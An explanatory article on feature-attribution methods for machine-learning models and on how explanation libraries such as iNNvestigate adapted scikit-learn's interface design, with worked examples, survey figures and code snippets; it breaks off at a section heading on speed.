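# Designing explanation software for non-experts: what attribution libraries took from scikit-learn

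## What does explanation software compute, and who uses it?

Explanation software is code that helps people understand why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Much of it computes attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to that output. Most people who want these scores use a library of ready-written code instead of programming the mathematics themselves. *midr* (2025), a paper about a different explanation package, describes the Python library shap as the most widely recognised implementation of a method called SHAP. Another library, iNNvestigate, has an interface based on that of scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library for Python with a small, uniform set of commands.

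### Models, features and attributions

A model, here, is a function fitted to data. It takes $n$ numbers, called features, and returns one or more outputs. A credit model's features might include income and existing debt, while an image classifier's are pixel values. A classifier usually returns one score per class, so the user has to choose one to explain, which is called the target. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, uses the score of the highest-scoring class but notes that any other output would work.

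Once the target is fixed, the model is a function from $n$ numbers to one number, $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}$. An attribution method turns the same $n$ numbers into $n$ scores, $e:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and so does its attribution, which software normally draws as a heatmap over the image. Methods that calculate attributions very differently can share an interface because they take the same inputs and return an array of the same shape.

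*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution scores relative to a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. The paper's reason is that people who blame an outcome on a cause are implicitly comparing that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition, it suggests a black image as the baseline.

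Attributions are post-hoc explanations, meaning that the software computes them for an already trained model. The alternative is a glassbox model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) favors glassbox models where they are feasible, but notes that nobody knows how to build many modern systems, including large language models, in that form. Attributions are also local. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) calls an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it concerns the logic of the whole model.

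Attribution is only one kind of explanation (others give rules or similar examples), and its scores are easy to overinterpret. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn in particular against reading the scores as causes. A high score for income in a credit model describes how the model arrived at its output. It doesn't show whether a rise in income would make the applicant more likely to repay, except under assumptions about the data that users seldom state.

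### Five ways to compute the scores

**Input times gradient** is the simplest of the common methods. The gradient of a model is the list of its partial derivatives, that is, how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. The method multiplies each feature's value by its derivative:

$$e_i(x)=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The idea comes from linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that practitioners regularly multiply a linear model's coefficients by the feature values when they debug a prediction. The method fails where a model's output stops changing with its input. Their example is a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero, even though it is the only thing that changed the output.

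**Integrated Gradients**, which the same three researchers proposed as the remedy, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$e_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps, which the inventors put at between 20 and 300.

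**Occlusion** does without derivatives. The software replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a reference value, runs the model again and records the drop in the output:

$$e_i(x)=f(x)-f(x\text{ with feature }i\text{ replaced})$$

The method then moves on to the next patch. It computes each score by removing one patch and leaving everything else in place, so it can miss what happens when two features are redundant.

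**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one near a single input. For an image, the software first divides the picture into segments of similar colour. It makes many copies with random segments blanked out, runs the model on every copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Then it fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the outputs from which segments were present:

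$$\arg\min_{g}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of $g$ against $f$, weighted by closeness $\pi_x$ to the original input, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ short enough to read. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if $f$ curves strongly even close to the input, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully.

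**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on them. Suppose that $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is the amount by which learning $i$ changes the output, averaged over every order in which the features could become known:

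$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. Most models cannot accept an input with holes in it, so the software has to fill in the unknown features, either from a baseline or by averaging over background data, a sample of other inputs. The scores then sum to the difference between the output and the output with nothing known. The exact calculation covers $2^n$ sets of features, over a million when $n$ is 20, and in practice most software samples. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's versions, runs a regression much like LIME's, but with weights that they derived so that the full regression returns exactly the Shapley values.

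### What each method needs from the model

Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs, so they work on a model behind a web service as well as on one loaded on the user's computer. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients also need derivatives, which neural-network frameworks compute automatically. Derivatives are of no use for a model such as a decision tree, because its output changes in jumps.

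None of these methods has to work through the model layer by layer, but others do. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes shares of it back through the network, using a separate rule for each type of layer. Deep SHAP, a faster relative of Kernel SHAP for neural networks, also works backwards through the network's components. These methods are far more work to implement, because the library has to handle every type of layer a user's model might contain. One of Alber's short examples handles two-dimensional convolutions, the standard layer of an image network, but fails on fully connected layers until a second rule covers them.

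Layer-by-layer methods are typically faster than Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion, which evaluate the model many times. Alber counts 32 evaluations per image for Integrated Gradients, 1,000 for LIME and 3,136 for occlusion.

### A worked example

A model with two features, $f(a,b)=3a+2b$, outputs 7 for the input $a=1$, $b=2$. With a baseline of zero for both features, $a$ contributes $3\times1=3$ and $b$ contributes $2\times2=4$, which sum to 7.

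Every method above gives this answer. The derivatives are 3 and 2 everywhere, so multiplying by the input and averaging along a line give the same scores. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output from 7 to 4, and setting $b$ to zero lowers it from 7 to 3, so the drops are 3 and 4. The order in which the features become known makes no difference. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that, for any linear model with a zero baseline, input times gradient, occlusion and two of the layer-by-layer methods all give each feature a score equal to its coefficient times its value. A different baseline would change the scores but not the prediction.

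Even here, a reader who used the scores to decide which feature to change would pick the wrong one. Feature $b$ has the higher score, but raising it by one unit adds only 2 to the output, while raising $a$ by one unit adds 3.

The agreement also ends when features interact. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(a,b)=ab$ at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1 and neither feature has any effect alone. The table gives the scores for both models with a zero baseline and, for LIME, no penalty term.

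| Method | Needs from the model | Scores for $3a+2b$ at (1, 2) | Scores for $ab$ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | Gradient | 3 and 4 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients along a line | 3 and 4 | ½ and ½ |
| Occlusion | Outputs | 3 and 4 | 1 and 1 |
| LIME | Outputs | 3 and 4 | Equal, between ½ and 1, depending on the weights |
| Shapley values | Outputs | 3 and 4 | ½ and ½ |

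When a model multiplies two features and outputs 1, occlusion assigns a total credit of 2, because removing either feature reduces the product to zero. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values split a credit of 1 between the features. All three calculations are correct, but each measures a slightly different thing. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree with each other. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(a,b)$, at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $a$, while the Shapley calculation gives half to each feature. They call the preference between the two somewhat subjective.

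### Libraries, interfaces and defaults

A library's API, or interface, is the set of classes, functions and arguments through which a user's code calls it. A default is the value the library uses for an argument the user leaves out.

Alber's bare LIME script is about forty lines long, and whoever writes it has to choose how finely to segment the image, what to put in place of a missing segment, how many altered copies to make, how quickly the weights fall with distance and how strongly to penalise large coefficients. A library can reduce this to a call that names the model, the method and the input, because someone else has already made the other choices.

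### The users and what they want

Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) and sorted the people involved with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders are mostly data scientists and engineers. Breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, know the subject or the law well enough to find fault with a model, though they may know little about machine learning. Consumers, such as physicians or bank staff, act on the output. One person can hold several roles.

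Data scientists mostly want to find out what is wrong with a model. They look up odd cases, compare versions and check that the features driving the predictions are plausible. One person Hong and colleagues interviewed found the top features banal and the fifth and sixth more useful, because those might reveal something new.

Domain experts have knowledge that the builders lack, and they want to check the model against it. Physicians in the interviews almost always asked for the reasons behind a prediction, and one data scientist in healthcare said they would rather hear which aspects of a patient they could change. Attributions do not directly identify those aspects, as the linear example shows. Research scientists may care less about the model than about what it has learned from the data, and Alber names the natural sciences among the fields where researchers want to extract knowledge this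 way.

Auditors want a record they can check later. In the payment-fraud system that *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) examines, compliance officers and regulators need tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked transaction. The system's data scientists want to know whether the importance of its 87 features is drifting. A heatmap or bar chart may be enough for the data scientists, but it may be nearly useless to auditors unless the software also stores the model version and settings that produced it.

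Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 58.8% chose understanding patterns in data, 58.8% increasing trust, 52.9% debugging and only 8.8% regulatory compliance. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to reply, so the figures are a rough guide at best. Still, 70.6% had used feature attribution, spread over 16 techniques.

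### Easier to call, easier to misread

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) set out two terms for ways that the use of automation can go wrong. Misuse, which they defined as overreliance on automation, means relying on a tool's output beyond what it supports. Disuse means ignoring output that would have helped, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as underreliance.

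When explanation software is hard to use, people are less likely to use it and can miss flaws in their models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. Despite that accuracy, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to occur almost entirely in one class. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that people without machine-learning expertise could use LIME to pick the classifier that would do better on new data, which is a good argument for making such tools easily accessible. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise recommended Integrated Gradients as something "even novice practitioners" could apply, and Alber wanted standard software to lower the barrier for non-experts.

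Toolkits have lowered the barrier to entry, at least in industry. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found wide praise for toolkits that spare people from writing everything from scratch. More than 120 of the studies also reported that people doing this work often lacked the expertise for it, and some of them misused the tools or misread the results. The review covers fairness and privacy tools as well as attribution, so the count does not measure misread attributions alone. But the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests a similar problem with explanation methods. In that survey, 52.9% had chosen their method for ease of implementation or good documentation, against 29.4% for the rigorous research behind it, and 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

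A function that is easier to call attracts more users, including people who cannot tell when its result misleads. The software gives them little help, because a poor choice of baseline or sample size does not normally cause an error, and the call still returns $n$ scores in the right shape. A data scientist in finance, who knew to run LIME more than once, told Hong and colleagues that its results varied greatly with the random seed.

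## What makes scikit-learn's interface easy for non-experts?

Scikit-learn is free and covers standard machine-learning algorithms, including linear models, decision trees and clustering. The project started in 2007, and its core developers were mostly researchers in fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and computer science. Buitinck, Louppe and colleagues designed its interface for people who are not experts in machine learning, and described it in *API design for machine learning software* (2013). iNNvestigate later adapted this interface.

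Non-experts still need basic Python to use scikit-learn, which in 2013 had no graphical interface, unlike its rivals Weka and Orange. The developers preferred to work on the code interface, partly because complex work in a graphical interface can be hard to reproduce. The design therefore suits a scientist who has data and knows some Python but has no training in the algorithms, and does little for a physician or bank clerk who doesn't write code.

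### Five principles

The first principle is consistency. All objects in the library share a small set of methods, which in Python are functions that belong to an object, and the documentation describes them in the same way everywhere. Under the second, inspection, users can read both an object's settings and whatever it has learned from data, such as the coefficients of a linear model. (The library also has a module named `inspection`, with tools for examining trained models, which is a separate thing.)

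The third principle is to have few custom classes (templates from which a program makes objects). Only learning algorithms have their own classes. Data stays in ordinary numerical arrays, with one row per sample and one column per feature, and settings are plain numbers or strings where possible. Many scientists who use Python already know these arrays, so they have less to learn before they start using scikit-learn.

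The fourth principle, composition, means building complicated procedures out of simple ones already in the library. The last is sensible defaults. Wherever an operation needs a setting, the library supplies a value that should give a reasonable first attempt at the task, though Buitinck and colleagues did not promise the best result.

Scikit-learn's defaults help most with the first algorithm a person tries, because they can run it before they understand its settings. When they try a second algorithm, the consistent interface lets them use the same commands.

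### From settings to predictions

Four lines are enough to train a classifier, use it and grade it:

```python
model = LogisticRegression(C=0.1)
model.fit(X_train, y_train)
labels = model.predict(X_test)
accuracy = model.score(X_test, y_test)
```

The first line creates an estimator, scikit-learn's basic object. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, and `C` controls how freely its coefficients can grow. The constructor, the code that creates the object, only stores this setting and receives no data. *Developing scikit-learn estimators*, the library's current guide for developers, forbids even checking in the constructor whether a setting is valid. The checks go in `fit` because other parts of the library can change the settings later, and a check in the constructor would have to be repeated there.

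`fit` takes the training inputs and their correct labels, works out the coefficients and stores them in the object. By convention, the names of learned values end in an underscore, so a user can tell that a person chose `C` and the algorithm found `coef_`. A second call to `fit` normally discards the results of the first, which is useful in a notebook, where people often rerun the same lines on different data.

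Buitinck and colleagues compare the sequence to a function that takes its arguments in two stages. The settings $\theta$ determine a learning algorithm $A_\theta$, and the training data $D$ then determine a model:

$$\theta\mapsto A_\theta,\qquad A_\theta(D)=f$$

Scikit-learn uses the same object for the learning algorithm $A_\theta$ and the fitted model $f$. `fit` returns that object, so a user can write `LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train).predict(X_test)` on one line. A stricter design would use two objects, but the developers thought that linked pairs would confuse newcomers and double the number of classes to maintain. They acknowledged that separate models would be easier to move to another computer without the rest of the software.

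The last two lines of the example use the trained model. `predict` returns a label for each new input, and `score` compares predictions with the correct answers. For a classifier, the score is normally accuracy, the share of labels that are right, but `score` can use any measure for which higher is better.

Some estimators change data instead of predicting from it, and these have a `transform` method. `StandardScaler`, for example, learns the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each feature $j$ from the training data, and then converts any input to

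$$z_j=\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Because the object has stored $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$, it applies the same conversion to test data as to training data.

The user can replace logistic regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, by changing the first line to `model = RandomForestClassifier()`. The other three lines stay the same.

### Pipelines and grid search

A pipeline chains several estimators into one. If it consists of a scaler followed by logistic regression, calling `fit` fits the scaler, transforms the training data with it and fits the regression to the result. Calling `predict` applies the stored scaling before predicting, so the user can't forget to scale the test data. Every step except the last must be a transformer. The pipeline has the same methods as its last step, and the rest of the library can treat it as a single estimator.

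Grid search uses this uniformity to choose settings. The user lists some values to try, and the software splits the training data into $K$ parts. For each combination of values, it trains on all the parts but one, scores the result on the part it left out, and repeats this until every part has had its turn. It keeps the combination with the best average:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{score}\big(A_\theta(D_{-k}),\,D_k\big)$$

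where $D_k$ is the part left out and $D_{-k}$ is the rest. An example in the release highlights for version 1.9 of scikit-learn tries three values of `C` with five parts. That takes 15 rounds of training, plus a final one on all the data with the winning value. Grids grow quickly when there are several settings, so the library also has a randomised search that tries a fixed number of combinations.

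Scikit-learn's search code only has to change an estimator's settings, call `fit` and call `score`, so it works as well on a pipeline as on logistic regression. Without `score`, the software could still train all the candidates but could not rank them. Explanations have no equally accepted score.

Automatic tuning is also only as good as the score it maximises. `LogisticRegressionCV`, a version of logistic regression with a built-in search, uses accuracy unless the user chooses another score. Accuracy treats a correct prediction made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. Log loss accounts for the difference, and logistic regression already minimises it in training, along with a penalty on large coefficients. According to scikit-learn's release notes, *Version 1.9* (2026), log loss will become the default in version 1.11 because it is "a much better default scoring function".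 Until then, users who don't choose a score are tuning for one that the developers consider worse.

Grid search and pipelines are meta-estimators, which are estimators that contain other estimators. They are powerful, but they require users to build objects inside objects, and Buitinck and colleagues considered this added complexity whenever they thought about adding one. One meta-estimator handles a problem with $K$ classes by training $K(K-1)/2$ classifiers, one for each pair of classes, which is 45 for ten classes. Most users never need it because every classifier in the library already handles more than two classes.

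### Objects that qualify by their methods

A pipeline accepts any object that has the right methods, an approach programmers call duck typing. The usual alternative is inheritance, which requires an object's class to descend from an approved parent class. Duck typing let outsiders write compatible tools without building on scikit-learn's own classes. By 2013 they had produced an astronomy package and a commercial random forest that followed scikit-learn's conventions.

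The project has since moved partly back towards inheritance. Estimators now carry tags, which are machine-readable notes on what they can do, such as whether they accept sparse data (arrays that are mostly zeros). The release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* (2024) list a warning for estimators that don't provide tags, and a request that developers inherit from `BaseEstimator`, a parent class that does. The function `check_estimator` also tests whether a new estimator follows the rules. This is more work for developers, but it makes outside packages more likely to behave as users expect.

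### Documentation and changes up to 2026

Scikit-learn's interface was always meant to be used with documentation and examples. Buitinck and colleagues report that every feature had to have both, and that at least two developers who had not worked on a major change had to review it.

Version 1.9, released in June 2026, kept the basic pattern of constructor, `fit` and `predict`. Much of the change has been in the help around it. In a notebook, an estimator now appears as an interactive diagram that users can open to see the settings, with a description of each and a link to the documentation. Since version 1.9, they can also see the learned values. Some of these ideas came from direct contact with users, but according to scikit-learn's blog, the proposal then waited about a year and a half because the project lacked resources. Version 1.9 also gives a clearer error message when someone puts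 a class in a pipeline instead of an object, for example by leaving off the brackets. An experimental feature adds progress bars and a running record of the score during training, so far for only a few estimators.

Even a stable interface can change in ways that break old code. The first code example in the 2013 paper creates `LogisticRegression(penalty="l1")`, which applies a penalty that can push coefficients to exactly zero. The developers deprecated the `penalty` argument in scikit-learn's *Version 1.8* (2025) and scheduled its removal for version 1.10. The replacement is `l1_ratio=1`, which isn't obvious from an old tutorial.

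Gaël Varoquaux, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, wrote in June 2026 that users like scikit-learn's routines because they tend to be "fire-and-forget", meaning they run reliably on many kinds of input. This is convenient, but a routine that runs reliably can still give a poor answer.

### How easy is it in practice?

Buitinck and colleagues offered scikit-learn's popularity as evidence for its interface, including hundreds of scientific citations and 37,000 visitors a month to the online documentation, but they did not test the interface on users. So many people presumably wouldn't have visited if they had found the library unusable, but it was also free, and Python was already common in science. The central idea was not unique to scikit-learn, since Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019) note in *Probabilistic supervised learning* that Weka and two R libraries also wrap their algorithms in objects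 with a uniform interface. They call Buitinck and colleagues' 2013 paper a seminal exception in a field that hardly studies interface design.

The best evidence on where users get stuck comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In *What Do Developers Ask About ML Libraries?* (2019), Islam, Nguyen and colleagues examined 3,243 highly rated posts from up to March 2018 about ten machine-learning libraries. Three doctoral students each sorted every post by the stage of work it concerned, and they disagreed about only 177. The table compares questions about scikit-learn with the median for the ten libraries.

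| Stage | Share of scikit-learn questions | Median of ten libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 26% | 20% |
| Choosing and creating a model | 25% | 27% |
| Training | 18% | 18% |
| Evaluation | 9% | 6% |
| Tuning settings | 4% | 1% |
| Prediction | 7% | 5% |
| Not about machine learning, such as installation | 11% | 16% |

Scikit-learn does not stand out as easy here, although shares of questions are a crude measure because they show which stages caused more trouble than others, not how many users had trouble. People also still had to prepare their data, even though the library uses familiar arrays. Questions about data of the wrong type made up 2.9% of the scikit-learn posts, a larger share than for MLlib, Theano or TensorFlow, and Islam and colleagues found that the library did not check some of its type requirements.

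The library was also an outlier in questions about which algorithm to choose and which settings to tune. Changing algorithms takes one line, but users still have to work out which one to use. Islam and colleagues attribute the tuning questions, of which there were only 36, to the many optional settings, whose right values are hard to guess. Scikit-learn was also one of the few libraries with general tools for model selection, which may have given its users more to ask about.

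Other studies confirm that scikit-learn has many settings. For one decision-tree algorithm, *Do Not Take It for Granted* (2022) counts 14 in scikit-learn, nine in the R library caret and six in Weka, and credits scikit-learn with giving users more control. *Improving the Learnability of Machine Learning APIs by Semi-Automated API Wrapping* (2022) looked at code from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and concluded that scikit-learn's developers could remove many classes, functions and settings without affecting existing users. But it argues for keeping some functions that nobody in the sample used, such as shortcuts that combine two steps, because they make the interface consistent. So two of the design's aims, a small interface and a consistent one, sometimes conflict.

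Islam and colleagues also found misuse of the libraries at every stage. They counted a post as misuse if the accepted answer corrected how the person had called the library. In one case, a programmer reached the desired accuracy after 5 rounds of training with one function but needed 60 with another. The second function required the user to shuffle the data before each round but produced no error when the user didn't, so the only symptom was slow training.

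Defaults can hide mistakes in the same way. Islam and colleagues point to AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers, and argue that people will leave its optional settings alone, get a poor model and see no warning. Their example is unconvincing because they expect the default learning rate of 1.0 to prevent learning, when that is the value in the standard algorithm. But they are right that software rarely warns about a setting that is valid but unsuitable. Scikit-learn's developers do add checks for clearly meaningless input. Since version 1.9, for example, `fit` raises an error if every sample has a weight of zero.

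Islam and colleagues left a detailed analysis of misuse to later work, so they don't report how common it was. The people in their study were probably not complete beginners. The median person asking about scikit-learn had a reputation score of 474 on the site, and the researchers treated anything above 50 as reputable. If fairly experienced programmers misuse such libraries, beginners are unlikely to do better, though they may make different mistakes.

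### Tasks that don't fit

The call `fit(X, y)` assumes that everything the algorithm needs is in a table of inputs, a list of outputs and some settings. Hayes (2019), in *srlearn*, lists several kinds of learning that need more than this. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, so it needs a simulator. Active learning needs a person to answer questions during training. Graphical models, which represent how variables depend on one another, need assumptions about which variables are independent, unless the software infers them.

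Scikit-learn's developers have mostly left such tasks out. Buitinck and colleagues ruled out reinforcement learning in 2013 because it would need quite different data formats and interfaces. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same answer for deep learning, and rejects graphical models for "the foreseeable future". This keeps the interface uniform, but it also means the evidence for that interface comes from tasks that suit it.

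Other developers have extended the pattern instead. Gressmann and colleagues adapted it to models that predict a full probability distribution rather than a single value. Hayes's library learns from facts about people and their relationships, for example to predict who has cancer from who smokes and who is friends with whom. The user describes the permitted relationships in an extra object called `Background` and passes it to the constructor. After that, `fit` and the prediction step look much as they do in scikit-learn. The difficult part for a non-expert is writing the `Background`, because it requires knowledge of the problem that no general default can supply.

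## How did "fit and predict" become "fit and analyze"?

iNNvestigate is a Python library that puts around ten attribution and related methods for neural networks behind one interface. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018), in *iNNvestigate neural networks!*, explain why they built it: theory did not settle which method was best, so researchers had to compare the methods in practice, and without shared code this took a lot of work. In a later chapter, Alber writes that the interface "mimics" the one in scikit-learn.

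### Scattered code and exported models

Many inventors of attribution methods published code for whichever framework they used. Alber's survey lists Caffe for Grad-CAM, TensorFlow for Deep SHAP and scikit-learn for LIME. Someone who wanted to try all three on one network could spend more time moving it between frameworks than looking at results.

*The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) provided three versions of a single method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The Caffe version, written in C++, could use the many trained networks available for that framework, while the Python and Matlab versions were easier to read and change. Users ran the Caffe version by typing a command with three arguments: a configuration file, a text file listing images and the class to explain for each, and a path prefix.

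Some explanation tools take the model as a file, which the user has to export before explaining anything and again after retraining. iNNvestigate instead takes the model as an object in memory, built with the framework Keras. An earlier package, DeepExplain, also worked this way. Alber argues for this approach because it adds no export step and lets people run several methods on the same model in one program. Someone who has only a saved model can load it with Keras first.

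### Create, fit, analyze

In version 1 of iNNvestigate, the whole procedure took four lines:

```python
network = load_trained_network()
analyzer = innvestigate.create_analyzer("pattern.net", network)
analyzer.fit(training_images)   # only for methods that learn from data
result = analyzer.analyze(new_images)
```

The second line creates an analyzer, which holds the model and the chosen method. A user can switch methods by changing the name to `"gradient"` or `"deep_taylor"`, much as a scikit-learn user can swap logistic regression for a random forest. The last line returns an array with the same shape as the input.

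The user also has work to do before and after these lines. The image example in the iNNvestigate README first removes the network's softmax, the final step that turns raw class scores into probabilities. Each probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so analyzing it would mix evidence for one class with evidence against the others. After calling `analyze`, the user has to add up the three colour channels, rescale the numbers and draw the picture.

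The user also decides which output to explain. By default, `analyze` explains the one with the highest score. In one of Alber's examples, a network reads a handwritten 3 as a 2, and the default analysis shows what counted towards the 2. To find out what counted against the 3, the user has to set the analyzer to accept an output number and then pass the number for the 3 to `analyze`. For the 3, several methods pointed to a stroke at the lower left, though Alber calls it a "leap of faith" to assume such results are meaningful.

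### Why some methods need data

Only two methods in the library, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, learn anything in `fit`. Both come from *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), which argues that a model's weights alone cannot show which part of the input carries the information.

Their example has two features and can be pictured as two microphones. The first picks up a voice $y$ plus a hum $\varepsilon$, and the second picks up only the hum:

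$$x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}y+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\varepsilon$$

A linear model with weights $w=(1,-1)$ subtracts the second microphone's signal from the first and recovers the voice exactly. The two weights are equal in magnitude, but the second microphone picks up none of the voice, and its weight serves to cancel the hum.

If the voice is 0.5 and the hum is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2. Input times gradient then gives scores of 2.5 and −2, which are mostly hum. Kindermans and colleagues instead estimate the direction in which the input changes along with the output, which they call the pattern:

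$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

Here $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the output. If the hum is unrelated to the voice, the pattern is $(1,0)$. PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by the pattern and the output, and gives scores of 0.5 and 0. The method needs `fit` because it has to estimate the covariance from a sample of inputs. It doesn't need labels, because $y$ is the model's own output.

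Which answer is correct depends on the question, though Kindermans and colleagues call theirs the correct one. A scientist who wants to know where the voice is should prefer 0.5 and 0. An engineer debugging the model might not, because those scores don't show that the model relies on the second microphone. If that microphone failed, the output would be wrong.

In a neural network, the software estimates a pattern for every neuron. Many neurons use a ReLU, a function that replaces negative outputs with zero, so their weights only have to cancel distractions when the output is positive. For these neurons, the method uses averages over the inputs with a positive output, written $\mathbb{E}_+$:

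$$a_+=\frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy]-\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_+[xy]-\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\big)}$$

PatternNet then does the usual backward gradient calculation with the patterns in place of the weights, and PatternAttribution does it with the product of the weights and patterns.

Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16, a standard image network. For each neuron, they split the input into an estimated signal and a remainder, then measured how well the remainder could still predict the neuron's output. The less it could predict, the better the estimate. In the higher layers, the weights did hardly better than random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. The comparison used new images, but it somewhat favours the patterns because the team derived them by optimising the same measure.

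One team took three to four hours to learn the patterns on four graphics processors (GPUs). Alber and colleagues report less than an hour on one GPU for a dataset of similar size. Once the patterns are learned, each explanation takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation, and the user can save the analyzer and load it later.

For every other method, `fit` does nothing. iNNvestigate's documentation describes the default version as a "stub that eats arguments". SignXAI, a later package, contains a modified copy of the code in which the stub also warns the user that the analyzer doesn't need training. This is a sensible way to keep one interface for all methods, because a user who calls `fit` unnecessarily gets a warning instead of a crash.

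Where `fit` computes something, its details come more from Keras than from scikit-learn. It takes the same arguments as Keras's `fit`, including the number of inputs to process at a time, so people who had trained their network in Keras already knew how to use it.

### The shared backend

Most of the methods in iNNvestigate work backwards through the network, from output to input, but differ in what they do at each layer. Alber therefore splits the software into a backend that handles the route through the network and short rules that define each method.

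The backend treats the network as a graph without loops, in which each layer is a node. It sorts the layers so that each comes after the layers it depends on, then goes through the list in reverse. At each layer, it adds up the values coming back from all the places the layer's output went, and applies a rule that turns the sum into values for the layer's inputs. Alber notes that programming and debugging this can be tedious, and without the backend each inventor of a method would have to repeat it.

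A developer registers each rule with a condition, such as "this layer contains a ReLU". Layers that match no condition get the ordinary gradient, so a developer adding a new method only has to write rules for the layers where it differs from the gradient.

| Method | Condition | Rule going backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | Ordinary gradient everywhere |
| Guided Backprop | Layer contains a ReLU | Set negative returning values to zero, then apply the gradient |
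| PatternNet | Layer has weights | Apply the gradient with patterns instead of weights |
| One version of LRP | Fully connected layer | "Epsilon" rule |
| | Convolutional layer | "Alpha-beta" rule |

A common LRP rule shows what such a calculation looks like. It divides each neuron's relevance $R_j$, meaning its share of the output score, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, ignoring negative weights:

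$$R_i=x_i\sum_j\frac{w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

A neuron with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and 2 outputs 7. If its relevance is also 7, the rule assigns 3 to the first input and 4 to the second. If the second weight were −2 and the relevance were still 7, the first input would get all 7.

Alber considered a simpler design, in which the developer attaches the rules to the layer types before anyone builds the network. That would tie the model's code to the explanation method. With iNNvestigate's design, users can analyze a network that someone else built and trained without explanations in mind. The software can also rearrange the network first, for example by merging two neighbouring layers that are easier to handle as one.

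The backend can't cover every network. Alber and colleagues left blanks in their comparison of methods and networks where a method did not support the architecture. SignXAI's copy of the code checks the model when the user creates an analyzer and raises an error if it finds an unsuitable layer, such as a softmax for methods that can't handle one. For a non-expert, an error is much better than a plausible but meaningless heatmap.

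### Wrappers

Some methods consist of running another method several times. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the input, calculates the gradient for each copy and averages the results:

$$e(x)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k)$$

where each $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh sample of noise. iNNvestigate builds it from two parts, a gradient analyzer and a wrapper that adds the noise and takes the average. Developers can put the same wrapper around any other analyzer.

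This is close to scikit-learn's principle of composition, but users ask for `"smoothgrad"` by name and the library puts the parts together, so they don't have to nest objects themselves.

### Speed

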